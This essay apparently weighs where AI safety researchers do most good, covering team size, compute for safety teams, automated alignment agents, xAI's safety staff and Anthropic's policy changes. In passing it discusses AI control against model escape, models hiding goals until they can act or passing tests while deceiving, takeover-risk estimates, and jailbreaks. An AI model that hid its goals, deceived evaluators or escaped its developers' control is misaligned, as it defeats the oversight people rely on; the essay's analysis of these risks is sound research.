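Alignment seems closer to physics than to pure mathematics because it is experimental and needs expensive shared equipment, but this is a guess. In physics, a team needs about 13 people and stops gaining much from size at about 25. If the same is true of alignment, and the field growth analysis is roughly right about the labs, the next person would do the most good at OpenAI, whose team of 15 is within that range, and Meta's team is too small.

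The critical-mass curve in the earlier calculation was steepest at around 60 people, three times the highest of these estimates. Replacing 60 with 13 changes the answer. Four teams of 25 would then remove 93 percent of the risk, even with no spillover between them, while one team of 100 would remove 25 percent.

This evidence has several weaknesses. Kenna and Berche left out engineering because they found no clear pattern in it, and much of what a safety team does is engineering. The ratings came from panels of academics, who may simply think well of large, famous departments. Good groups also attract money and grow, so quality may drive size. *Academic research groups* (2015), a later paper on the same model, replies that there should then be no levelling off, which helps but doesn't settle the question. Waldinger's evidence that departments don't matter to established scientists is better,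 because the Nazi government did not choose whom to dismiss based on how well their departments were doing.

*Academic research groups* also notes that studies based on citation counts had found no sign of critical mass in the traditional sense of a sharp threshold. In the Kenna and Berche model, too, quality rises steadily with each added person. None of this supports a sudden change in quality at a group size of 60 or any other size.

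### Do large teams have fewer new ideas?

A well-known result seems to count against big teams. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017) examined more than 50 million papers, patents and software products and found that small teams tend to open new directions while large teams extend existing ones. Nature published the final version in 2019.

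They used a measure called the disruption index. Take all later papers that cite either a given paper or any of its references. Let F be the number that cite only the paper, B the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R the number that cite only the references. The index is (F − B)/(F + B + R). A score near 1 means that nearly all of these later papers cite the paper without citing its references, and a negative score means that more of them cite it with its references than without.

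Huang and Xie challenged this result in October 2026 in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*. They point out that the index falls as a paper's reference list gets longer, because a later paper is then more likely to cite at least one of the references. Larger teams cite more, so they score lower regardless of their ideas. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of single authors, larger teams scored higher. They also built a new index that scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. Disruption rises with team size on that index too, in every decade from the 1970s to the 2010s.

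Lin, Yang and Wu replied within the month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (2026), arguing that the new index scores almost every paper as disruptive. One of their examples is a 1995 paper reporting a Bose–Einstein condensate, a very cold state of matter, in sodium, a few months after another group had made one in rubidium. The original index gives it −0.55, which fits a paper that extended somebody else's discovery, while the new one gives it +0.61. The new scores are higher because a reference with fewer than half as many citations as the paper itself can't produce a negative score, and most reference lists contain many obscure papers. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers that the original index scores as extending earlier work, the new one scores 106 as disruptive.

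Lin and colleagues also compared papers with equal numbers of references and found that teams were still more likely than single authors to produce strongly developmental work, meaning the bottom 5 percent of scores. This answers only part of the criticism, because large teams could produce more of both the most developmental and the most disruptive papers, so both sides may be partly right.

The dispute matters less for labs than it appears. "Team size" in these papers is the number of authors on a paper, and a lab with 100 alignment researchers can run thirty projects of three or four people each. If small teams do have fresher ideas, that is a reason for a big lab to keep its projects small.

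### The 20 percent promise

Having more colleagues doesn't help an alignment researcher who can't run experiments, and experiments on large models need a lot of computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. It promised the team 20 percent of "the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

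In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), about half a dozen people familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team said it never got close to the promised 20%. Researchers could ask for extra chips between quarterly budget meetings, but managers routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. The team did publish a paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but according to one source the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas. The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, had complained publicly a few days before the article appeared that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute".

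Two years later, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz gave a more exact figure in a New Yorker investigation, which Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) summarised in April. According to Tech Brew, they reported that the team got around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

The promise was vague enough that even this might not have broken it. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI was still on schedule when it disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders had resigned. The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the team's share of the total would have shrunk as the company bought more.

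OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 people, but its size didn't get it enough chips. Sources told Kahn that Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI founder who co-led the team, was the only member with enough standing inside the company to argue successfully for them. Sutskever stopped working at OpenAI after voting to fire Sam Altman in November 2023. Most of the sources said the shortage got worse from then on, although one said it had been bad from the start.

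Researchers would have a reason to spread out if each lab set aside a fixed number of chips for safety, regardless of team size. A 26th researcher would then add no chips and leave slightly fewer for the other 25. Researchers at four labs can draw on four allocations, some of which may be half unused for lack of staff. This argument fails if labs allocate chips per researcher, or if a bigger team can negotiate for more.

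Comparing how much compute the labs give safety researchers today is mostly guesswork. A commenter in *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic* thought Anthropic was more generous than DeepMind but gave no number, and neither did DeepMind's own recruiters. A number would also need context, such as how old the chips are and whether managers can take them back when a product launch is running late. A candidate with offers from two labs could ask both about this and might learn more than any outsider has.

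### Access to unreleased models

Two experiments in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) show which kinds of work depend on being inside a lab. In the main one, AI agents looked for ways to reduce bad behaviour in small models whose weights anyone can download. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on a single chip. A university group or a small team at any lab could do the same.

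The second experiment used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours looking for training data that would fix ten kinds of failure in the early version. With the best data it found, the early version scored 65 percent on an automated audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full training. That data contained about 2,400 examples, while published training methods for other models have used hundreds of thousands or more. Only someone with Anthropic's permission could have run this experiment, because the company doesn't release partly trained models.

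Every frontier lab has such intermediate versions of its models, and researchers can normally study only their employer's. A team at a second lab can therefore study versions that the first team can't, however large the first team is.

### When agents run the experiments

All of this assumes that people do the research, but they did very little of it in the main experiment by Chen and colleagues. The experiment targeted ten measurable failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up, trained a small model and submitted it for scoring, then started again. The agents never saw the test questions. A separate monitor read their code and rejected any method that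 used test data or copied a stronger model's answers.

The best method for each failure reduced it significantly, and the gains mostly held up on a test the agents hadn't been told about and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 human researchers, each with at least a year in technical AI safety and a paper on one of these failures, had up to eight hours to design a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Five agents working that long cost around $130 at about $4 per agent-hour, not counting the chips, while one human working eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour cost $1,200.

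The contest favored the agents. The humans got one try and couldn't use the result to improve, while the agents' best score came from roughly 150 attempts and so owes something to luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat the scores as directly comparable. They also concede that researchers at frontier labs, with more time and better incentives, might have had stronger ideas. Another finding may matter more for jobs. Agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

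The study also contains the closest thing yet to a test of peer effects in alignment research, though the peers are AI agents. Five agents could read one another's results on a shared forum. When the researchers removed the forum in a run on sycophancy, the agents closed 17.1 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, down from 23.3 percent. Removing the literature survey had a larger effect, reducing the figure from 29.4 to 20.7 percent. These were single runs, so repeating them could easily give different numbers. But the agents are all copies of the same model, and a lab can run as many as it has chips for.

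If AI agents can build and run experiments, a lab gains less from hiring extra people to do it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher spends 70 percent of the week on this work and the rest deciding what to try and whether to believe the results. If agents took over all the building and running, the researcher could complete about 3.3 times as many projects (1/0.3), but would also need about 3.3 times as many chips.

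The need for chips could grow much faster than that. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only when a model works on its own for days, so each test would take many long runs. A trial that needed 100 chips for a week would use more than 30,000 times as much computing as one of theirs, and no lab would readily repeat it 150 times. Agents would then be of limited use to a safety team in Superalignment's position.

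### Who judges the results?

The agents succeeded where somebody had already built a good test, but much of alignment research has no such test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2026) warns that in those areas, agents could produce convincing research with serious mistakes that neither they nor the humans checking them notice. The lab would then wrongly believe that its next model was safe. This could happen even if the agents didn't want to cause harm.

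Models so far seem poor at telling good safety research from bad. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models pick the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans. Random guessing would match at least 55 of the 92 labels about 4 percent of the time, so 60 percent was weak evidence of skill. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The newer models are far better than their predecessors at mathematics and programming, but there is little sign that their judgement of research has improved.

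This makes people with good research judgement more valuable, and it isn't obvious that they should all be in one place. If one expert picks the better proposal 77 percent of the time, a majority vote of three such experts will pick it 87 percent of the time, and a vote of five 92 percent, as long as their mistakes are independent. These figures are optimistic, because experts who learned the field from the same papers and colleagues will tend to make the same mistakes. Most of the benefit comes from the first few experts. Chen and colleagues have published their code, so a few people with good judgement at another lab could run the same agents on models that nobody at Anthropic can access, if that lab gave them the chips.

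## What can a few safety researchers do at a lab that neglects the risk?

A lab that doesn't take the risk seriously probably won't give its safety researchers many chips or much authority. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the non-profit Redwood Research, thinks a handful of such researchers could still do a lot of good. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), he imagines a company with ten employees who worry about catastrophe from misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended. Its leaders sometimes mention AI risk but don't take misalignment very seriously, perhaps least of all the possibility that a model might hide its goals until it can act on them.

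A very cautious company might insist that its AIs have less than a 1 percent chance of escaping in their first year of use. Shlegeris worried that too much safety planning assumes a responsible developer with a big lead over its rivals. If powerful AI arrives soon, Shlegeris expects at least some of the leading companies to look more like the one with ten employees worried about the risk.

### Three jobs on a small budget

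The ten could try to do what a responsible company's staff would do, on a smaller scale. They could gather concrete evidence that the company's models are dangerous, to make colleagues and leaders more willing to act. They could add safety measures that make a model less likely to escape or do other serious damage. Or they could do alignment research to produce a model that people can be as comfortable as possible deferring to.

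Shlegeris mostly works on safety measures, so the post focuses on them. The ten can't order anyone to do anything, but the company is run like a startup, where people can often just do what they want done. The ten can carry on as long as the company finds it easier to let them than to fire them, so their measures can't demand much of the company. Shlegeris sometimes imagines them having 3 percent of its computing power.

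The company will also drop any measure that makes an engineer's job harder. The ten can build something as complicated as they like for their own use, but they can't expect a few hundred engineers to fill in a form before every training run. Shlegeris was enthusiastic about methods that keep the complexity inside one team. Redwood develops such methods, so it has some stake in the scenario, though Shlegeris says the scenario is an important part of why they do the work.

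### Is ten much better than zero?

Shlegeris wrote that ten safety researchers at a lab that neglects the risk are "much better than zero", and that every major AI developer should have at least some. If that's right, it is a strong argument for spreading researchers across many labs.

The earlier curves give very different estimates of how much the first ten safety researchers reduce a lab's risk. With diminishing returns, they remove a third of it. If critical mass is 13 people, as in physics, they remove about a quarter. If it is 60, they remove less than a tenth of 1 percent. But the curves include only safety researchers, and most of the objections to Shlegeris's post were about everybody else at the company.

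Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that there are "approximately zero useful things" that don't make anyone's work harder. Shah thought Shlegeris vastly underestimated how complicated production systems are and how many constraints the companies that build them face. Even finding out how something works means bothering a colleague. Another commenter agreed, adding that engineers in a hurry get a system barely working and move on. Anyone who wants to change it later has to offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it.

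Someone defending the scenario answered that Shah was generalising too much from Google, which has more complicated production systems than most companies, and that the ten would work mostly on the company's internal models, where fewer things can go wrong for customers. Shah allowed one exception, which was that the ten might review, after the fact, what the company's models had been doing internally. That would still inconvenience some people, but probably not many, especially if the company also learned something it wanted to know from the review. Another commenter suggested safety measures that improve the product, such as catching jailbreaks.

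So a careless company would probably tolerate some safety measures, mostly ones that benefit it. This helps less than it seems to, because companies already have commercial reasons to stop jailbreaks but much weaker reasons to check whether a model is hiding its goals, which is the problem the ten researchers joined to work on.

Shah also objected that ten randomly chosen safety researchers probably wouldn't achieve much, though a really well-selected group might achieve something. The scenario's defenders mostly conceded this. At least some of the ten would need serious hustle and political skill, which one defender called atypical among AI safety people, though not totally absent. This weakens the case for spreading researchers evenly, since a brilliant experimentalist who hates meetings may be close to useless at such a company but very useful at Anthropic or DeepMind. Sending the right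 people also means giving up more, because they would be valuable anywhere. One commenter asked whether the low-resource measures they could manage at a careless lab would beat what they could do at another company, and said it depends on the people.

Other replies described ways in which the company could make the job impossible:

- It might keep information in silos, so that the ten can't see the riskiest projects and have to persuade someone on each team to check for them. Shah thought that no one even has to intend this, because information flows badly by default in any fast-moving company with more than a thousand people.
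- It might decide that people who worry about misalignment constantly cause problems, and stop hiring them.
- It might automate so much of its research that a tiny trusted group can run the most important project in secret, perhaps because leaders fear leaks.

The company might stop hiring safety researchers, which seems a particular problem for the strategy of spreading them across many labs. Ten researchers who push hard for changes might win more of them in their first year but make it harder for the next ten to get hired. If they never push, the company has little reason to object to them but also little reason to change.

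Gathering evidence has a similar problem. A careless company might prevent the ten from publishing, or even from looking for evidence. But its leaders might distrust outside research and be convinced only by a test that insiders run on the company's own model. The commenter who raised both points didn't know how to reconcile them, and it's hard to see how anyone could without knowing the leaders.

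### 3 percent, 1 percent or 0.3 percent?

The commenters also argued about how much computing power the ten would get. One of them, who had persuaded Shlegeris to raise the estimate to 3 percent, reasoned that a company like this might have around 1,000 researchers, so ten people would get 1 percent if computing power were divided equally. But the ten might get more because some of the work they want to do, such as monitoring how staff use the models or training a model to give good forecasts and advice, is easy to justify for several reasons.

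Shah also started at 1 percent, then lowered the estimate to about 0.3 percent, or perhaps 1 percent for a well-selected group. Shah reasoned that safety teams need less computing than the teams that make models more capable, and that safety work is less useful to the company, since otherwise its other researchers would already be doing it. Another commenter thought 3 percent was probably more than OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team, and doubted that a rushed company would give that much to people working on something it didn't care about.

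Superalignment's experience supports the lower estimates. Its roughly 25 members reportedly got a share that, scaled down to ten people, would be 0.4 to 0.8 percent. Superalignment also had a public promise and a founder of the company arguing for it, which Shlegeris's ten would lack. The most likely figure is probably close to Shah's.

Shah didn't think this mattered much, because a team can do useful safety work with 0.3 percent of a lab's chips. At a lab with 200,000 chips, that is 600, enough to run nearly 29,000 of Chen and colleagues' half-hour trials a day. Experiments on the lab's largest models would use up the allowance much faster. Still, colleagues would probably lose patience with the ten researchers before the team ran short of chips.

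### One careless leader or several careless equals

Shlegeris's advice depends on what the other labs are doing. If a careless company is clearly ahead, the more responsible companies behind it should perhaps put less effort into making their own models safe and more into research that the leader can use. The leader's models are the most dangerous, and far more people who worry about them work outside the company than inside it. The ten people inside would get the company to adopt the outsiders' research.

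If several companies are about equally capable and only some are careless, the few safety researchers at a careless one should concentrate on stopping it from causing a catastrophe. They should leave research meant for everyone to people at the more careful companies, who have access to equally good models.

In both cases the ten mainly do implementation work. Dispersing researchers this way requires fewer people than putting 25 at each lab. A large team elsewhere can do most of the research, as long as each careless lab has a few people who understand it and can adapt it to their own systems. The ten might not know which situation they are in, though, because labs keep some of their best capabilities private, which can make it hard to tell how far ahead a rival is.

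One reader asked whether this means that fewer safety people should quit leading labs. Shlegeris usually advises people against leaving a company with very few safety staff, depending on their skills, but said that these arguments don't apply to Anthropic. Many people there will try to put reasonable safety techniques in place, so one more person adds much less. Working there might still make sense, especially for someone who thinks it is a good place to do exportable research.

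This is a claim about marginal value, and it would hold even if Anthropic were the most careful lab. It assumes that the many people already there can get their measures adopted. If they can't, despite their numbers, the next person at Anthropic might be worth more than Shlegeris thought, or the first ten elsewhere might be worth less.

### Planning for low political will

Ryan Greenblatt, who works with Shlegeris at Redwood, later extended this reasoning from single companies to governments. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) describes five situations that differ in how much anyone with power is willing to do about misalignment.

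| Plan | Who is willing to act | What safety work gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, cooperating closely | About ten years |
| B | The US government | One to three years |
| C | The leading AI company | A lead of two to nine months |
| D | A small team inside the company | A little computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

Plan D roughly matches the scenario of ten people on the inside. Greenblatt estimates that the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans, ranges from 7 percent under Plan A to 75 percent under Plan E. These estimates are one person's judgements, but the argument depends only on the difference between them being large.

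Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Plan A has a 5 percent chance of happening and a 7 percent takeover risk, while Plan D has a 40 percent chance of happening and a 40 percent takeover risk. A project that halves the risk under Plan A lowers the overall risk by 0.05 × 3.5, or about 0.18 percentage points. A project that removes only a tenth of the risk under Plan D lowers it by 0.4 × 4, or 1.6 points, which is about nine times as much.

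Even so, some people may do better to plan for a less likely future. Commenters on Shlegeris's post had a similar argument about when powerful AI will arrive, and one pointed out that the best plan might help only in a minority of futures, because some plans are so much more useful than others. It may also be better to move from a bad plan to a better one than to do well under the bad one. Under Plan E, Greenblatt would focus on increasing political will. The ten could contribute to that too, since evidence from inside a company might persuade people who wouldn't listen to a non-profit.

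Plans C and D both depend heavily on people who work at AI companies, and Plan D needs them at companies that don't much want them.

### xAI's two or three people

xAI is the closest real example, though its team was smaller than the one Shlegeris imagined. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, reported for the Washington Post that xAI's AI safety team had just two or three people for most of 2025, while similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. Elon Musk had founded xAI in 2023 as what he said would be a safer alternative to OpenAI.

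By his own account, Devin Kim tried to do roughly what Shlegeris recommends while he worked at xAI. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim joined in 2024 as one of the company's initial hires and rose to a key leadership position within months. Kim alleges in his lawsuit that Musk expected appropriate safety testing, but that Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who supervised Kim, ignored this and rejected the safety measures Kim wanted. He also alleges that Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to company leaders on AI safety. xAI and its owner, SpaceX, didn't immediately respond to requests for comment.

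In early December 2025, three of the senior people responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour at xAI announced they were leaving. The same month, xAI built its image-editing tools into Musk's social network, X. In 11 days around the new year, its model Grok produced an estimated 3 million sexualised images, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Siddiqui and colleagues found that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned managers that its AI tools could produce such images. Those teams had also struggled to work out which xAI team to contact, so the commenters' worry about silos was realistic.

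Ba left in February 2026. Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) describes him as the co-founder who led research and safety. In *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, a Verge report from the same month, a former employee said Grok turned towards sexual content partly because the company had let its safety team go and had little or no safety review left. One of the Verge's sources said Musk saw safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*.

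This seems to conflict with Kim's claim that Musk wanted testing and Ba refused it. Perhaps Musk wanted tests for weapons but disliked limits on what Grok could say or draw. All of these accounts come from people who had left, some of them anonymous and one suing, so it isn't clear who was blocking what.

### What xAI published

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, the safety report that leading labs usually publish alongside a new model. It had agreed at a summit in Seoul the year before to be open about its risk assessments. As Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, recounts, Dan Hendrycks, an outside safety adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities but gave no details of the results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless".

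In August xAI published its first model card and a safety framework, six months after a draft that had promised an update within three months. AI Lab Watch criticized the framework in detail in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. For loss of control, xAI's standard was that a model should lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie when told to support a particular conclusion. A model that behaves well in tests to hide its goals would pass easily. AI Lab Watch also argued that a company with only a few safety staff can't do safety research or put more than trivial measures in place, and doubted that xAI would have the will to do so even with more people.

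Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, thinks it's great for certain kinds of people to work on safety at companies like xAI, though he admits that this didn't work out for many of OpenAI's safety staff.

The Information reported in September 2025 that xAI had already broken the framework by releasing another model, Grok Code Fast 1. A later framework from xAI (2025), dated 31 December, describes "careful measurement" of deception and sycophancy, but treats an AI escaping its developers' control as speculation. This is close to the lip service in Shlegeris's scenario.

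### Can insiders take credit for any of the changes?

A few safety researchers can probably do some good at such a lab. Norman Mu, who led xAI's safety team and was apparently one of the three people who left in December, wrote in a farewell post that the team had produced the company's first official framework, its first model cards and several rounds of safety training. There is no reason to doubt this. Writing such documents takes expertise, and without Mu's team they might have come later or been even worse.

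But outside pressure helped the insiders. xAI had made its promise in Seoul, and critics had spent weeks publicly attacking the company over Grok 4. It is hard to separate the insiders' influence from that pressure. For example, after xAI said it had put safeguards on Grok 4, AI Lab Watch found that the model would still explain how to make sarin, a nerve gas. About a week later it no longer would. Someone inside xAI presumably fixed this, and two or three people can manage a small fix like that, but they may have done it because somebody outside was checking.

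Outside pressure seems to have mattered more when xAI later began recruiting for its safety team. The recruiting began after the image scandal, while regulators in California, Britain and the European Union were investigating. *Member of Technical Staff*, an xAI job listing online in mid-2026, was for a product safety engineer to work on the image and video tools that had caused the scandal. California had also passed a law, SB 53, that requires the largest AI companies to follow their own safety policies. Olson still counted only two or three safety staff at xAI in March 2026, so the recruiting had made little difference by then.

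In September 2026 SpaceX released Grok 4.7 with new safeguards. The company says the model set records on two tests of how well models block malicious requests, one for biology and one for hacking (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). This is a real change from a year earlier, when Grok 4 would explain how to make sarin. The three senior people had announced their departures nine months before the release, so most of the credit probably belongs to whoever replaced them, or to the regulators and customers who gave SpaceX a reason to care. Both tests cover only misuse by people, and a model could do well on them while pursuing goals of its own.

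## Does a large safety staff make a lab more careful?

xAI had too few safety staff to change what its leaders wanted. A lab with a hundred or more might be different. If enough safety staff in one place can make a company more careful, that is a reason to concentrate them even if they would do equally good research elsewhere.

### How staff influence a lab

Safety staff usually have a part in launch decisions, because they run the tests and write the reports that executives read before releasing a model, but often they can only advise. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies. The institute also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can stop a release without the executives' agreement.

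Anthropic's staff are somewhat better placed to notice and report safety lapses. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, describes an officer who oversees the company's safety framework and an anonymous channel for employees to report suspected violations. Employees with ordinary clearance also get unredacted versions of the company's risk reports, so they would know the details if an executive tried to play down a danger.

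Leaders also need safety staff to interpret the evidence. A chief executive probably can't judge alone whether an odd test result means a model is hiding something, so whoever explains the result has some influence over what the lab does next.

Much of the influence is more routine than this. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop people from using jailbreaks to get help with chemical and biological weapons. Staff had to build classifiers, which are filters that read a model's inputs and outputs, into the company's production systems. They also had to keep the filters cheap to run, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, rule on requests for exemptions, and get the companies that resell Claude to run the same filters. This required help from busy people in many departments, who had their own opinions about what was dangerous.

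Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have managed it without something like its safety framework, which made clear to everyone that this was a company goal. Later, when somebody wanted to change a filter, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next public report. A few people could have written the framework, but a larger staff seems to help in holding other departments to it month after month.

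Safety staff also interview candidates and recommend friends, so a lab that starts with many careful people will probably hire more of them. Safety staff can threaten to leave, too. A lab can cope with one resignation, but if a whole team left, it would lose people who understand its models and some of the candidates who wanted to work with them.

### "The one actually good scaling lab"

A commenter called Ray, replying to Mark Xu's post *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*, used this kind of influence to argue for Anthropic over DeepMind. Ray treated safety culture as a threshold that a lab either reaches or doesn't. In late 2024, Ray thought Anthropic was still below it, but had enough well-meaning staff, and leaders close enough to them, that it might become "the one actually good scaling lab" (a scaling lab is a frontier lab). Ray thought DeepMind had too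 many people and too low a proportion of the right ones. Another commenter made the milder point that DeepMind is harder to influence because it is larger and more bureaucratic.

Ray's main worry was that "decisionmaking processes can be fake", and that they will be by default. A company can hold safety reviews and publish policies while its real decisions follow its incentives. Ray had spent tens of hours trying to understand and influence the culture at both labs, and wanted someone at DeepMind to explain why the problem was fixable there. But Ray also assumed that DeepMind's safety staff couldn't say anything very persuasive in public, which makes the claim hard to refute.

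The DeepMind staff who replied to Xu didn't take up this challenge. The fullest defence came from a commenter who thought most people overestimate Anthropic's lead on safety and overlook DeepMind's "bright spots". The commenter noted that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had supported an international research body for AI modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. DeepMind's governance team had written about international coordination, on which Anthropic had said very little, and DeepMind had engaged publicly with arguments that advanced AI could end in disaster. But Google controls DeepMind, and the commenter wasn't sure how much the views of Hassabis or the governance team would count. That doubt has held up. In July 2026 reviewers for the Future of Life Institute saw a gap between what Hassabis says in public and how Google behaves politically, and described the company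 as "largely uncooperative on policy".

Ray thought it would be good for the world to have at least one good lab, but found it hard to say why. This is a serious gap, because in the earlier calculation with four equally risky labs, even a perfect safety team at one of them removed only a quarter of the risk. To do more, a good lab would have to reduce the risk from the other three, perhaps by showing that a safeguard is affordable or by giving governments a warning they believe.

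Ray said Anthropic would show it had crossed the threshold by publicly spelling out why the problem is so hard and by planning, in at least some circumstances, to push for governments to shut down development worldwide for 20 years or more. Anthropic has moved partway. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among more than 1,000 tech employees who asked the US government in July 2026 to support a coordinated slowdown, although the company had by then dropped its own promise to pause.

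### How large does a committed minority have to be?

Groups can tip from one convention to another, at least on small matters. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker, Brackbill and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, randomly paired members saw the same photograph of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost some if they didn't. Nobody could see what the rest of the group was doing, but each group soon settled on one name.

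Then people working for the researchers, who made up 15 to 35 percent of each group, began pushing a different name and never gave way. Below about 25 percent they failed, and at 25 percent or more they got most of the others to switch. In one case a single extra person made the difference. *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie and colleagues, 2011) had earlier used a computer model to put the tipping point nearer 10 percent, and Centola and colleagues expect it to vary with the setting.

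Safety staff are well below either figure. Olson counted 373 safety staff at four labs, or 3.4 percent of their combined workforce, and 25 percent would be about 2,750 people. Even if all 600 or so technical safety researchers in the world joined one lab of average size, they would make up only about 18 percent of its staff.

The size of the safety staff may be the wrong measure, since many engineers and managers also worry about catastrophe. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic and wasn't on its safety staff, resigned and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, publicly agreed about the danger and put the chance above 10 percent over the next decade, as The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports. People with such fears may already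 make up more than a quarter of Anthropic's staff. But Coxon thought they were locked in a race because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. If he's right, Anthropic may have tipped long ago toward the view that careful people should win that race.

Companies also differ from these groups in ways that mostly help whoever is in charge. Centola's players had no reason to care which name won, and all had about equal influence. At a lab, a few executives and directors decide whether to release a model, investors want a return, and many employees own shares that could lose value if a rival gets ahead. Nobody could fire the players pushing the new name, whereas OpenAI has closed safety teams and dismissed safety researchers. The groups also had no competitors. If everyone at one lab agreed that its next model needed three more months of testing, other labs could still release theirs.

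Hierarchy sometimes works in a minority's favour, because one worried chief executive can do more than a quarter of the workforce can. The experiments probably apply best to habits that colleagues learn from each other, such as whether an engineer reports an odd result or quietly reruns the test. A large safety staff could plausibly change these important habits, but it's much less clear that the same process could get a company to delay a product.

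### What OpenAI's staff did with their power

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board ran the non-profit that controlled the company and owed its duty to humanity rather than to investors, so it formally had final authority. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. By 22 November the company had agreed to reinstate him, and most of the directors who fired him lost their seats.

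This is the clearest example so far of a lab's staff overruling the people formally in charge. They used that power to bring back a chief executive who, according to one of the directors who fired him, had misled the board about safety. Even Ilya Sutskever of the Superalignment team, who had voted for the firing, signed the letter. Because so few employees held out, many of the other safety staff probably signed too.

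They may have had good reasons, because if the company had collapsed, many of its researchers would have continued their work at Microsoft without a non-profit board overseeing them. Employees also had money at stake, since a planned sale of their shares valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

The threat worked because nearly everyone made it and they had somewhere to go together. A safety team that wanted to delay a launch would not have that broad support, because most of its colleagues would want the launch to go ahead. The company could also release the model without the team's help. In a dispute over safety, the employees with the most power may be the ones who build and sell the product.

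### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic is a better place to look for the influence of safety staff, because they probably have more standing there than at any other frontier lab. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, listed levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each one required. Anthropic committed to pausing if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards for that level were ready.

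On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published a version of the policy without that commitment. The company still promises some things regardless of what competitors do, such as keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. But it now presents more demanding measures, including security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing its models, as recommendations for the whole industry. It had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

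Anthropic (2026) said that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but it can't show that the risk is high either. That uncertainty made it harder to persuade others to act. Governments had done little, and one company might be unable to build the safeguards for the highest levels alone. One executive told TIME that it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

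The people inside the company who assessed the model also had an incentive to conclude that it hadn't reached a high threshold, because declaring that it had would have led to enormous costs or a pause.

Karnofsky, who helped invent this kind of policy in 2023 with the outside evaluator METR, led the rewrite. The record therefore doesn't support the idea that executives overruled the safety staff. Karnofsky argued for dropping the promise because, in his view, unilateral commitments to pause were never a good idea, and pausing alone in today's political climate would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" while encouraging its rivals.

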